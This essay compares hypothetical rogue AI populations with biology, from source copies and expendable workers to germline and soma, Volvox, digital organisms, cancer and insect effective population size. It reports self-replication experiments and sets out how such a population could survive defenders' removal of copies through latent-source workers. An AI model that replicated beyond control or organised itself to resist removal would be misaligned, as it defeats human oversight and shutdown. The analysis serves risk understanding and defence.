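# Protected source copies and expendable workers in rogue AI populations

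## Source copies, workers and the biology behind the comparison

A rogue AI population is a group of copies of an AI system that run and multiply without human authorisation or control. Such populations are hypothetical so far. Two populations of a thousand running copies each could be organised differently. In the all-copying population, every copy can make further copies. In the divided population, ten copies make all the new ones, and the other 990 carry out tasks and leave no descendants.

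Both populations have 1,000 copies, so counting can't distinguish them, but they would respond very differently to losses. Suppose a defender removes half the copies at random. The all-copying population keeps multiplying from the 500 that remain. The divided population almost certainly does too, since the chance of removing all ten breeders is about one in a thousand. But a defender who knew which ten were the breeders could stop the copying by removing only them, provided that none of the other 990 could take their place.

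A source copy makes new copies and passes its changes on to them. A worker copy performs tasks and leaves no descendants. Two well-studied arrangements of this kind in biology are the split between reproductive cells and body cells in animals and the split between queens and workers in insect colonies.

### What a copy contains and what a descendant inherits

An AI agent built on a language model includes weights, a harness and text. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model turns input into output. The harness is the software that runs the model and connects it to tools. The text consists of the agent's instructions and any notes it has written. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that the agents that copied themselves in a 2026 test by the safety group Palisade Research transferred both weights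 and harness to the new machine.

These parts differ in how they pass from parent to descendant. Copying a weight file takes few resources and produces an exact duplicate. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, therefore concludes that a model which reproduces only by copying its file does not evolve, because its descendants are all the same. Descendants could differ if each parent also passed on a collection of training text that varied from copy to copy, and each descendant trained further on it. Hintze describes this mechanism but did not test it.

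Notes change far more easily than weights. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* describes an experiment in which instances of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read notes left by earlier instances. By the fifth generation of notes, the success rate had risen from 45% to 84%. So a population can improve while its weights stay fixed. Biologists would call this "soft" or Lamarckian inheritance, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inheritance Systems* describes as the transmission of environmentally induced variations. The gain came from accumulated learning, though. Selection would require competition between rival sets of notes, and Digital Trends mentions none.

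A copy may not include model weights. *personality self replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers agents that send their requests to a commercial model hosted elsewhere. A descendant of such an agent inherits its text and software, while the weights stay with the company. Another LessWrong post, *persona self replication experiment*, reports that a persona, meaning a stable character that a model adopts, directed its own transfer to models with different weights. It transferred to a version of GPT-4o that lacked it and, a little less faithfully, to Llama-70B, which has a different architecture. It had help from a more capable model and access to fine-tuning services.

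"Descendant" is therefore unclear until one says which part is being followed. It also matters whether anything passes from a worker back to its source. If a worker's notes go back to the source, and the source passes them to later copies, those copies inherit the worker's experience even though the worker has no offspring. Nineteenth-century biologists argued over whether animals could inherit experience in a similar way.

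### Germline and soma, queens and workers

In 1868, as *Discovering, Integrating, and Reinterpreting the Molecular Logic of Life* recounts, Charles Darwin proposed that all tissues release tiny particles that gather in the reproductive organs and carry acquired traits to the next generation. The German biologist August Weismann rejected this. In *Das Keimplasma* (1892) he separated the germline, the cells that can contribute to offspring, from the soma, the body cells that cannot. As *Closing the circle of germline and stem cells* explains, the idea is that hereditary information can pass from germline to soma but not back, so offspring do not inherit a mutation in a parent's skin cell. According to *What Is Lost in the Weismann Barrier?*, Weismann also proposed a mechanism in which the germ lineage keeps a complete reserve of hereditary material, while dividing body cells receive unequal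 shares and end up with only part of it. *Environmentally Induced Epigenetic Transgenerational Inheritance and the Weismann Barrier* counts this mechanism among the inaccuracies in his theory. It was mostly wrong because most body cells keep the full genome and use only some of it.

In ant and honeybee colonies, the division is between whole animals. Queens lay the eggs, while workers forage, defend the nest and raise the brood. Biologists call this a reproductive division of labour. More than a century ago, the entomologist William Morton Wheeler saw a "striking analogy between the ant colony and the cell colony" that makes up an animal's body (quoted in *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms*). *Superorganismal anisogamy* explains that, in this analogy, queens and males are the colony's reproductive tissue and workers are its soma, the rest of the body. Sterile workers can still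 evolve useful traits. The usual explanation, summarised in *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*, is that colonies with better workers do better than other colonies, and the workers' relatives pass on the genes.

Takeuchi and Kaneko (2025), in *Generalizing the central dogma as a cross-hierarchical principle of biology*, treat germ cells and queens as instances of a pattern in which one part of a group transmits information across generations and another part uses it. They find the same pattern in single-celled ciliates, which keep one nucleus for inheritance and another for day-to-day functioning, and in the relation between DNA and protein. Its presence in so many unrelated systems suggests that it does not depend on any particular chemistry. Software would not necessarily evolve it, but a rogue population might have such a division because a person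 or an AI system designed it.

Takeuchi and Kaneko also warn against confusing the division itself with an early separation of the germline. Vertebrates and insects set their germ cells apart early in development. In sponges, one system of stem cells produces both body cells and gametes throughout life, although the body cells never turn back into stem cells. An AI source copy could likewise do ordinary work alongside its copying. A population could therefore have the division without guarding its source copies or keeping them away from the work.

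### Selection, chance and the number that counts

Evolution by natural selection needs heritable variation, or differences between individuals that their offspring inherit. Selection occurs when those differences affect how many offspring the individuals leave. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) notes that selection alone uses up variation, which mutation and genetic recombination replenish in living things. It adds that modern AI systems, which are often single monolithic models, do not naturally produce heritable variation.

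Only copies with descendants contribute directly to adaptation. Hintze measures an organism's fitness by its average number of viable offspring, and an offspring that cannot itself reproduce adds nothing to fitness or adaptation. That fits Hintze's replicators, which have no helpers, but ant workers contribute indirectly by helping the queen breed. AI workers could do the same for a source copy, but only if what they gain, such as computing power, returns to the source that made them and not to its rivals. Otherwise a source that produced excellent workers would have no advantage over one that produced poor ones.

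Variants also become more or less common by luck, a process called genetic drift. Suppose two variants are equally good and equally common among the breeders, and each new breeder descends from an old one picked at random. With a thousand breeders, each variant's share typically shifts by one or two percentage points in a generation. With ten breeders, it shifts by about sixteen. On average, chance alone eliminates one of the variants after about a dozen generations with ten breeders, and after about 1,400 with a thousand. The 990 workers in the divided population don't slow this down, because they don't breed.

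Population geneticists express the difference as the effective population size (Ne), which is the size of an idealised population in which chance changes variant frequencies as fast as it does in the real one. The all-copying population has an Ne near 1,000 if its members reproduce about equally. The divided population has an Ne of around ten, or less if two or three of the ten produce most of the later sources, an inequality called reproductive skew. A low Ne makes selection less reliable. Among ten breeders, a variant with a one per cent advantage does hardly better than one with no advantage, and a slightly harmful variant can take over by chance. Among a thousand, a variant with the same advantage will usually take over once it is common enough that chance is unlikely to eliminate it.

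Two things complicate applying this biology to software. First, drift among sources happens only when they replace one another. Animals die and have to be replaced, but ten source copies that run unchanged for a year do not drift, however many workers come and go. Second, drift requires differences among the sources, so if all ten are identical, their Ne has no practical effect until something makes them differ.

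### Workers that cannot reproduce and workers that do not

Some animals that help others to breed can become breeders themselves. Takeuchi and Kaneko note that this sometimes happens when the existing breeders die. They reserve their stricter category for helpers that can never breed. *Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism* reports that behaviour and physiology limit breeding by workers in ants, honeybees and some stingless bees, and that workers in many species have also lost all or part of their ovaries, or the organ in which a queen stores sperm. It also describes workers that mated and founded colonies.

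A latent source is the AI equivalent of such a worker. It has everything it needs to become a source copy but is not acting as one. A worker without the means might lack the weights, the copying software, or the ability to complete the process. The two kinds of worker can behave identically while the sources are running, but if the sources are gone, only a latent source has what it needs to replace them.

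A worker that has the files is not necessarily a latent source, just as a muscle cell has a full genome but cannot make an egg. The practical test for AI agents is whether a copy can repeat the process that produced it, which the "Recursive Replication" task in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures directly. A worker copy can also become a latent source as soon as it receives the missing file or program, whereas an ant that has lost her ovaries will not grow new ones. This difference is probably the weakest point in the analogy with sterile castes.

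### Making copies and giving orders

Source copies may not need to command the workers, since the queen in an insect colony does not need to assign jobs. *Vitellogenin Underwent Subfunctionalization to Acquire Caste and Behavioral Specific Expression* distinguishes the division of reproduction between queens and workers from the division of tasks among the workers. Those tasks depend on age, with young workers caring for the brood and older ones foraging outside.

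Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes an experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which a very large model, GLM-5.2, directed the installation of a much smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, across eight emulated devices. GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server and was never copied. It was not a source copy in the sense used here, because a change to its weights would not have changed any of the small models.

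A population that loses its commander may therefore keep multiplying without coordination, while one that loses its last source may keep working under orders for as long as its workers survive. In Anthropic's experiment, losing the director would also have stopped the spread, because no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

### The evidence and the three questions

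No one has observed a rogue AI population with protected sources and expendable workers. Commenting on the Palisade test, security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism, said that malware has copied itself for decades but that, as far as he knew, no one had done this in the wild with a locally run language model. In October 2026 Anthropic found that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could perform the separate steps of replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University described the likelihood of autonomous spread as "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed" in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

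Researchers disagree about how close uncontrolled evolution is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, accept that the self-copying seen so far is not a product of evolution, but they want regulation now because such copying could allow evolution outside human control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks they overstate how near that is. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he compares methods in which people set the benchmarks and control reproduction to the breeding of domestic animals, and reserves the term "going feral" for selection that no one controls. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find that distinction useful but hard to use in governance until someone attaches measurable thresholds to it.

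There is no rogue AI population to study, so the evidence has to come from organisms, digital experiments and security incidents that share part of the structure of protected source copies and expendable workers. Three questions apply to each.

The number of copies that matter for evolution depends on how many reproduce, how unequally they do so and how often they are replaced. The number of machines running a copy can be a very poor estimate of that number.

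New variants may come from copying errors, from learning that descendants inherit, or from deliberate design, and how they arise can matter more for the speed of adaptation than the number of breeders. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the three routes in a mathematical model. When selection can only spread behaviour that some individuals already have, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if those individuals start out rare. Inherited learning removes this dependence on starting frequency. If learning is effective enough, agents that generate and test several variants of themselves adapt fastest. The model assumes large lineages and so leaves out drift, but it gives a reason to doubt that a population with ten sources must adapt slowly, since ten sources that redesign themselves could adapt faster than a thousand that rely on copying errors.

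In the divided population, a defender has to remove at least the ten source copies. Removing those ten is enough only if no worker is a latent source and no one can restart a source from a stored file. If all 990 workers are latent sources, the defender has to remove every copy, as in the all-copying population.

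## Volvox and digital organisms: how a reproductive line separates from working cells

The freshwater alga *Volvox carteri*, a sphere of transparent jelly, is organised much like the divided population, with about 2,000 working cells, called somatic cells, and about 16 reproductive cells, called gonidia. According to *Molecular and cellular dynamics of early embryonic cell divisions in Volvox carteri*, the small somatic cells form a single layer at the surface, each with two flagella, the whip-like threads that propel the alga. The much larger gonidia lie just beneath them. Somatic cells cannot divide, but each gonidium can grow into a complete new alga. *Cell-Type Transcriptomes of the Multicellular Green Alga Volvox carteri* reports that the mother's somatic cells age and die after the young hatch.

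Only the 16 gonidia in this Volvox, fewer than one per cent of its cells, leave descendants. If someone removed them, the alga would keep swimming for a while but have no offspring.

The two kinds of cell come from the same embryo. A gonidium grows to as much as 1,000 times the volume of a somatic cell, then divides repeatedly without growing. Five equal divisions produce 32 cells. In the sixth round, 16 of these divide unequally, each producing one large and one small daughter. The large cells divide unequally twice more and then stop, while the small ones continue until the embryo has about 2,000 cells. Grochau-Wright, Nedelcu and Michod (2023), in *The Genetics of Fitness Reorganization during the Transition to Multicellularity*, explain that each cell's size then determines its fate. Cells less than 8 micrometres across become somatic, and larger ones become gonidia.

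A gene called regA becomes active in the small cells. Its protein probably switches off other genes that a cell needs to become a gonidium, but biologists haven't settled which ones. Photosynthesis genes are still quite active in somatic cells, at about half the level found in gonidia, which is evidence against an older hypothesis that regA limits the cell's growth by shutting down photosynthesis.

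Researchers discovered regA through mutants called somatic regenerators, whose somatic cells develop normally at first, then lose their specialised form and become reproductive. Every known mutant of this kind has a fault in regA, so one broken gene is enough to turn worker cells into reproductive ones. The change has drawbacks. A dividing cell cannot keep its flagella working properly, and heat stress that leaves normal somatic cells unharmed kills regA mutant cells.

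A normal *Volvox* somatic cell has the whole genome, and a single switch prevents it from reproducing. An AI worker would be in a similar position if it had the weights and the copying software but was instructed not to use them. Changing that instruction could turn the worker into a source. A worker that never received the weights has no counterpart in *Volvox*.

The switch seems older than the division between the two cell types. The single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* has a related gene, RLS1, which becomes active when light or nutrients run short and suppresses reproduction until conditions improve. Mutants without a working RLS1 multiplied faster than normal cells when phosphate was scarce, but survived less well in the long run. Grochau-Wright and colleagues argue that the ancestors of *Volvox* reused a gene of this type, making a temporary response to shortage permanent in the small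 cells.

### When specialisation pays

A *Volvox* cell gives up reproduction because it cannot keep swimming for long while it divides. *The group covariance effect and fitness trade-offs during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Michod, 2006) presents a simple model of this conflict. Each cell contributes b to reproduction and v to survival, and more of one means less of the other. A cell living alone needs both, so its fitness is w = v × b. A group's fitness is W = V × B, where V is the average of v across all its cells and B is the average of b.

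The order of the two steps matters. The covariance of v and b is, by definition, the average of v × b minus V × B. Rearranging gives

W = (average fitness of the cells on their own) − Cov(v, b).

When cells that are good at reproduction are bad at survival, the covariance between the two traits is negative, so subtracting it raises W. A breeder that cannot survive alone and a worker that cannot reproduce can make up for each other's weaknesses.

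Michod's example uses the curve v = e^(−4b), with b running from 0 to 1. A lone cell does best at b = 0.25, where v is about 0.37 and fitness is 0.092. A group of six such cells has the same fitness. If three of the six instead put everything into reproduction (b = 1, v = 0.02) and the other three into survival (b = 0, v = 1), then B is 0.5, V is about 0.51, and the group's fitness is 0.255, nearly three times as high. On their own, the breeders would have a fitness of 0.02 and the workers a fitness of zero.

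In Michod's simulation of 10,000 cells in groups of six, the cells had specialised completely by the hundredth generation. The gain was about twofold. It was smaller than in the example because the groups formed at random and some had too many cells of one type.

Specialisation doesn't pay for every curve. The table compares Michod's formula with two other simple ones.

| Trade-off | Survival left at b = 0.25 | Fitness of the best group of identical cells | Fitness with half breeders and half workers |
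|---|---|---|---|
| Convex: v = e^(−4b) | 0.37 | 0.092 | 0.255 |
| Linear: v = 1 − b | 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Concave: v = 1 − b² | 0.94 | 0.385 | 0.250 |

With the convex curve, even a little reproduction greatly reduces a cell's survival, so it is wasteful for every cell to do some of each. A group of generalists does better with the concave curve, because a little reproduction barely reduces survival.

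Michod, Viossat and colleagues (2006), in *Life-history evolution and the origin of multicellularity*, trace the convex shape to a fixed burden that a cell must take on before it produces any offspring. In these algae the parent has to carry its growing embryos as it swims, and larger species have larger embryos. A cell that never reproduces avoids this burden entirely. They therefore expect the curve to be concave in single cells and to become more convex as colonies grow. This fits the living species, since relatives of *Volvox* with 8 to 32 cells generally have no division between germ and soma, while *Volvox* species, which have 500 cells or more, do have one.

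Some experimental evidence supports the theory. In *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity* (2021), Bernardes, John and colleagues kept ten lines of *Chlamydomonas* with rotifers, tiny animals that eat algae, for about 500 generations. Afterwards, 49 of the 97 algae they sampled grew in groups, compared with 15 of 112 from cultures without the predator. The groups had a convex trade-off between survival and reproduction, as the theory predicts, but so did the single cells when the researchers pooled both treatments, which it does not predict. The experiment was also not designed to test whether a division between germ and soma would follow.

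In Michod's model, whether AI copies would specialize depends on how much the ability to copy interferes with other work. Copying a file takes so few resources that one copy could probably do both jobs, as in the concave case. Specialization would make more sense if maintaining everything that copying requires took a lot of resources and workers could do their tasks without it. A few sources could then maintain it for the whole population. Someone might also design a population with few sources to keep them safe, which the model doesn't consider.

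### Which changes reach the next generation

Michod's model also assumes that the cells in a group do not differ genetically, but in real bodies mutations create differences as cells divide. The biologist Leo Buss thought that these differences had shaped how animals develop. In *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987; reviewed by Seger, 1988, in *The Quarterly Review of Biology*), he argued that bodies evolved through conflict between genetically different cell lines, some of which forced others out of reproduction. Biologists call a cell line selfish, or a cheat, if it gains descendants at the expense of the body, without meaning that the cells intend anything.

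Offspring can inherit only mutations that occur before the germline separates or within the germline afterwards. Early separation therefore limits what the reproductive line can gain. The earlier it happens, the fewer cells can produce a heritable mutation. According to Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, the roundworm *C. elegans* has set its germline apart after four rounds of cell division.

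Experimenters have also removed these founding cells. Without them, sea urchin and *C. elegans* embryos develop normally, but their reproductive organs contain no eggs or sperm. But some starfish can regrow lost reproductive organs, and some segmented worms can form a new germline after splitting in two. It may be impossible to tell by looking at an intact animal whether its other cells could replace the germline, and the same would be true of an AI population whose workers included latent sources.

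Researchers dispute how much of animal development Buss's theory explains. Seger found it interesting but asked whether enough mutations arise within one embryo to drive the process, and thought only explicit mathematical models could answer this. Howe and colleagues add that the first animals probably had few cells, so harmful mutants would have been uncommon before reproduction. Buss (1983) himself noted in *Evolution, development, and the units of selection* that Weismann's doctrine of early separation does not apply to plants, fungi or the mostly single-celled protists. Among animals, the freshwater polyp *Hydra*, like the sponges, keeps stem cells that can still produce gametes.

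Most biologists now give more weight to the fact that many organisms begin life as a single cell. If a selfish mutant gets into an egg, every cell of the offspring carries the mutation, so there are no cooperative cells to exploit and the offspring competes poorly with normal ones. Nedelcu and May (2022), in *Group maintenance in clonal multicellularity*, point out that this can remove selfish mutants even from lineages that also have an early germline. They caution that the single-cell stage may have evolved for other reasons, since sexual reproduction requires one.

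Selection continues inside a protected germline. In men, some mutations make sperm-producing stem cells divide faster, so the mutant cells spread through the testis and produce a growing share of sperm with age. The same mutations cause developmental disorders in children who inherit them. A protected group of AI source copies could have a similar problem if the copies differed and some copied themselves faster than others.

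One-way inheritance is easy to build in software. In *Machine Zygote*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated agents that each had a germline of 102 numbers, used only for making descendants, and a separate controller that operated the body. Offspring combined the germlines of two parents. Replacing one parent's germline while holding everything else fixed changed five of the six behaviours measured in newborn agents, which shows that the germline caused the differences. The controllers stayed frozen during these tests and passed nothing back to the germline, but this separation was designed rather than evolved.

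An AI population could limit inheritance in the same two ways animals do. It could let nothing pass from workers to sources, so that new copies don't inherit what happened to a worker. It could also start every new worker from one stored file, so that they all begin identical, however much the previous ones had changed. Neither method protects against a flaw in the source, which every new copy would inherit.

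### A non-reproducing caste evolves in a computer

Work can also damage hereditary material directly. When cells produce energy, they release reactive forms of oxygen that can harm DNA. According to the "dirty work" hypothesis, this is one reason bodies have a soma, since reproductive cells can stay inactive and undamaged while other cells do the harmful work.

Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*, tested this with digital organisms, small self-copying programs that mutate and compete inside a computer. Each trial had 400 multicellular organisms of up to 25 cells, and each cell was a program. Cells earned resources by carrying out logic functions. When an organism had earned enough, the system picked one eligible cell at random, gave it a chance to mutate, and used it to start a new organism, which replaced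 an existing one.

Eight of the nine logic functions were dirty, meaning that each time a cell performed one, every instruction in its program had a small chance of mutating. Programs could also include an instruction that barred a cell and all its descendants from founding a new organism. The ancestral programs lacked this instruction and could acquire it only by mutation. The researchers counted barred cells as somatic only if they also did a disproportionate share of the dirty work.

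The researchers ran 30 trials at each level of damage. With no damage, barred cells never became common. At a mutation chance of 0.00075 per instruction, a worker caste evolved in all 30 trials. Barred cells made up 72% of all cells on average and did 99% of the dirty work. A typical barred cell performed 64 damaging functions, while a typical eligible cell performed fewer than one. At ten or more times that level of damage, barred cells became less common again, because the dirty functions wrecked any program that performed them and selection removed those functions.

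In the evolved lineages, the caste arose after eligible cells began to share the work unequally, which left some badly damaged and others nearly clean. The overworked cells lost their eligibility only later. To test whether the unequal sharing mattered, the researchers ran a control that spread the damage evenly over all eligible cells. No cell could then stay clean by leaving the work to others, and only about 6% of cells became barred.

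In a harsher environment, some functions were much more damaging than others. Workers evolved in 27 of 30 trials, and 24 of those 27 populations came to perform the most damaging function. When the researchers disallowed cells that were barred from reproducing, only three of 30 populations did so. Workers therefore let the organisms perform functions that would otherwise have harmed their descendants. But when the one harmless function gave unlimited rewards, neither workers nor the damaging functions evolved.

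The researchers then disabled the barring instruction in some cells of populations that had already evolved workers. These "defectors" became more common at first because they could found new organisms despite the damage they carried. Over time they died out because the organisms they founded passed more damage to their offspring and were outcompeted.

This experiment is the closest of these cases to software, and it shows that selection can produce a reproductive division of labour among programs. But the researchers supplied the multicellular groups, the barring instruction and the damage, so it is weak evidence about whether AI agents would develop such a division unprompted. Running a language model does not normally change its weights, which puts AI work near the zero-damage setting, where no caste evolved. An agent's notes are more vulnerable because they can accumulate errors or misleading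 material as it works, but a population could discard them and start again from a clean file, which the digital organisms could not do.

### Cancer and cells that outlive the body

In a mouse or a human, the separation between germline and soma fails most often through cancer. A mutation releases a cell from the normal limits on division, its daughters inherit the mutation, and further mutations can make some of them spread faster.

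One of the body's defences against this is the way it replaces worn-out cells. A few stem cells divide rarely and leave most of the multiplication to intermediate cells, whose descendants soon stop dividing and die. Most new mutations therefore arise in lineages that soon die out. Pepper, Sprouffske and Maley (2007), in *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution*, propose that this pattern persists in adult animals because it suppresses selection among body cells. Frequently replacing AI workers with copies of an unchanged source would have a similar effect, since no worker would last long enough to accumulate many changes.

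Howe and colleagues stress that an ordinary cancer dies with its host, whereas other cheats, such as insect workers that lay eggs, can leave offspring in later generations. Each cancer therefore has to evolve from scratch and has too little time to develop complex adaptations.

A few cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams have escaped this limit because their living cells pass from one animal to another. The dog cancer spreads mainly through mating and the devil cancer through bites. The tumour in a newly infected animal descends from the cells of another animal, which may have died long before. Because these lineages outlive their hosts, selection can act on them for many generations, and they have adaptations that help them avoid the host's defences.

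Transmissible cancer cells have not rejoined the germline, however. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos, in *Soma as transmission control in multicellular evolution*, define the germline by whether genetic material reaches the germline of the next generation, and puppies do not inherit the tumour's genes from their parents. The cancer is a separate lineage that lives as a parasite on the kind of animal it came from. By contrast, a *Volvox* somatic cell that becomes reproductive can produce new algae. An AI worker that regained the ability to copy itself might likewise produce more of the original population, or it might found a separate population that competes with the original for machines.

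Very few cancers become transmissible, partly because tumour cells need a living body and usually die with it. An AI worker may face a lower barrier because it can already run on a separate machine from its source. If it could copy itself, it would not first have to evolve a way to survive without the rest of the population.

### Would a released AI worker resemble a cancer?

Cells cooperate so closely because they are almost genetically identical. Evolutionary biologists measure genetic similarity as relatedness, which is 1 for clones and 0.5 for full siblings. A gene that makes its carrier give up reproduction can spread if the number of extra offspring its relatives have, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the number the carrier gives up. Among clones, the relatives only need to gain more offspring in total than the carrier loses.

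Slightly lower relatedness leaves room for cheating. The amoebae of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* gather into a stalk, whose cells die, and a head of spores. Their average relatedness in nature is 0.98, yet some strains get more than their share of cells into the spores. In the sea squirt *Botryllus*, where neighbouring colonies can fuse, some strains stop contributing to the shared body and put their cells into the reproductive organs. Biologists still disagree about whether near-identity is enough on its own. *Rapid Transition towards the Division of Labor via Evolution of Developmental Plasticity* describes one camp that thinks it is and another that thinks bodies also need mechanisms such as an early germline or control by the mother.

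Exact copies of an AI model differ even less than the cells of one body, so they lack the usual starting point of cancer, which is a copying error that makes a cell divide when it should not. If a worker receives the missing software, makes ten copies for the same purpose as its source would have, and then stops, it is closer to a starfish regrowing its reproductive organs than to a tumour.

But relatedness has to be measured at the gene that changed. Howe and colleagues point out that a new mutation is absent from all the other cells in a body, so relatedness at that position is zero even if the rest of the genome is identical. The same reasoning applies to an AI worker whose weights are unchanged but whose instructions now permit unlimited copying. If its descendants inherit those instructions, they will outnumber the lineages that still limit their copying. Exact copying would make this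 worse, because every descendant would inherit the fault intact.

Unchanged goals don't guarantee cooperation either. Clonal cells cooperate because selection favoured genes that helped copies of themselves in other cells. AI models have no such history, so identical weights need not make one copy serve another. Whether copies cooperate depends largely on what their goal refers to. If every copy aims at the same result in the world, it may not matter to any of them which one does the copying. If each copy aims to keep itself running, their goals conflict when machines are scarce, even though the goals are worded identically.

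The comparison with cancer is therefore realistic only if a released worker's descendants inherit the tendency to copy and their copying harms the rest of the population. A worker that copies only as its source would have is a replacement breeder. Harmful copiers would be harder for a rogue population to get rid of than for an animal species. Goldsby's defectors died out because their organisms had to compete with hundreds of others. A single AI population with no rivals lacks that competition, so runaway copiers could spread until they ran out of machines or damaged the work that supported them.

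At first, it matters little to a defender whether released workers are runaway copiers or replacement breeders, because either kind can rebuild a population after the original sources are gone. The difference may matter later, because runaway copiers could use up the resources of the population they came from, while replacement breeders would restore that population.

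## Ants, bees and termites: what a few breeders do to effective population size

A region with 100 ant colonies, each with one queen and 10,000 workers, contains about a million ants. Nearly all the genes in the next generation come from the queens and the males they mated with. The effective population size (Ne), which determines how strongly chance affects the spread of variants, is therefore only about 100 to 200. Biologists can calculate Ne from the number of offspring each animal leaves, and they have looked for its effects in the genomes of social animals.

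### How family sizes determine Ne

Chance matters more when a few parents have most of the offspring, because whatever variants those parents happen to carry become common. The usual measure of this inequality is the variance in offspring number, V. To find it, take each individual's number of offspring, subtract the average, square the result, and average the squares over the whole population, including everyone with no offspring. In a clonal population, where each individual has one parent, and with a constant size of N,

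Ne = (N − 1) / V, or roughly N / V.

The formula comes from the probability that two individuals have the same parent. In an ideal population, each newcomer's parent is chosen at random from the previous generation, so two newcomers share a parent with probability 1/N. In a real population, a parent with k offspring accounts for k(k − 1) of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of newcomers. The average of k is 1 and the average of k² is V + 1, so these pairs add up to N × V over all parents, and the probability of a shared parent is V / (N − 1). Ne is the size of the ideal population with the same probability, which is (N − 1) / V.

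If everyone is equally likely to reproduce, luck alone makes V about 1, and Ne is about N. Suppose instead that the ants are clonal and that each of the 100 queens has 10,000 offspring while the workers have none. Each queen's squared difference from the average is about 100 million. Adding these up for the 100 queens and dividing by a million ants gives a V of about 10,000. Dividing a million by 10,000 gives an Ne of 100, the number of queens. Doubling the number of workers would double both N and V and leave Ne unchanged.

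Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, derive the general result for skills and ideas that people copy from one another. If only R of N individuals can pass anything on, and all R are equally likely to do so, the variance in how many copies each individual leaves (V) is (N − 1) / R, and the effective population size (Ne) equals R. The result does not depend on sex or genes, so it also applies to copied software.

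Ne falls further when some breeders have many more offspring than others (reproductive skew). *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* (Waples, 2024) gives examples with ten parents and 75 offspring. Ne is about ten when the parents have similar numbers of offspring. It falls to 5.3 if only five of them reproduce and have 15 each, and to 1.8 if only two reproduce and one has 50 while the other has 25.

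A temporary fall in numbers also keeps Ne low after the population recovers. Deffner and colleagues describe a population of 1,000 that shrank to ten individuals ten generations ago and then recovered. Its Ne is only about 92, although it has 1,000 members today.

### Adjusting for two sexes

In species with two sexes, every offspring gets genes from a mother and a father, so the rarer sex has a disproportionate influence. With Nf breeding females and Nm breeding males,

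Ne = 4 × Nf × Nm / (Nf + Nm).

A hundred termite colonies with one queen and one king each would have an Ne of 200. Waples points out that the sex ratio has to be very uneven to lower Ne much. With nine females to every male, Ne is still 36% of the number of breeders.

Ants, bees and wasps need another adjustment because they are haplodiploid. Their fertilised eggs become females, which have two sets of chromosomes, and their unfertilised eggs become males, which have one. With F queens and M males, the formula becomes

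Ne = 9 × F × M / (2F + 4M).

If each queen mates with one male, the effective population size (Ne) is 1.5 per queen. *Speciation and hybridization in invasive fire ants* applies this ratio to an estimated Ne of 39 for the fire ants that founded the United States population, and infers that about 26 unrelated queens arrived.

The table applies these formulas to the region of 100 colonies. Every row except the last assumes that all colonies have the same chance of producing the next generation.

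| Breeding arrangement in the 100 colonies | Ne |
|---|---|
| One clonal breeder per colony | 100 |
| One queen and one king, both with two sets of chromosomes (termites) | 200 |
| One queen mated with one male, haplodiploid (many ants) | 150 |
| One queen mated with ten males, haplodiploid | 214 |
| As for many ants, but ten colonies produce all the new queens and males | 15 |

None of these calculations include the number of workers. Differences between colonies affect Ne far more than the details of sex do, since Ne falls by a factor of ten if only ten colonies succeed. *Recombination, chromosome number and eusociality in the Hymenoptera* (Ross, Blackmon and colleagues, 2015) notes that several queens in a nest, or several mates for each queen, reduce skew and so raise Ne.

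### Why a low Ne weakens selection

*The impact of social complexity on the efficacy of natural selection* (Roux, Ha and colleagues, 2024) gives a threshold below which selection has little influence on a variant. If the variant raises or lowers reproductive success by a proportion smaller than 1/Ne, it spreads or disappears almost as if it had no effect. The threshold is about 0.7% when Ne is 150 and 0.0001% when Ne is a million.

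By the standard formula for clonal populations, a new mutation that lowers its carriers' success by 0.1% spreads through an entire population with an Ne of 150 about 86% as often as a mutation with no effect. With an Ne of 10,000, it practically never does. A mutation that raises success by 0.1% spreads completely 20 times as often as a neutral one in the larger population, but only 1.16 times as often in the smaller one. A species with a low Ne therefore accumulates mildly harmful mutations and gains fewer mildly useful ones. Selection still removes severely harmful mutations.

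Some social insects may partly compensate for having few breeders by reshuffling their chromosomes more when they make eggs. This separates useful mutations from harmful ones nearby, which makes selection more efficient. Measurements in a few species show high rates. However, Ross and colleagues compared chromosome number, a rough stand-in for the rate, across 1,567 species of ants, bees, wasps and their relatives, and found no overall difference between social and solitary species.

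To see whether selection has been weaker in social species, biologists compare mutations that change a protein with silent mutations, which don't. Many protein-changing mutations are mildly harmful, while silent ones usually have little effect. The ratio dN/dS is the rate at which protein-changing mutations have become established in a species divided by the rate for silent ones. It is close to 0 when selection removes nearly every protein change and approaches 1 as selection weakens. Strong selection in favour of new proteins can also raise it, so researchers also use a statistical test called RELAX. Its estimate, k, is below 1 if selection of every kind has weakened and above 1 if it has intensified.

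### Termites against cockroaches

Termites evolved from cockroaches, and a typical colony has one queen and one king. Ewart, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Pervasive relaxed selection in termite genomes*, compared 1,491 genes in three termite and five cockroach species. The median dN/dS was 0.149 in the termites and 0.081 in the cockroaches. RELAX detected weaker selection in 24 to 31% of genes in the termites, depending on the species, and in 2 to 4% in the cockroaches.

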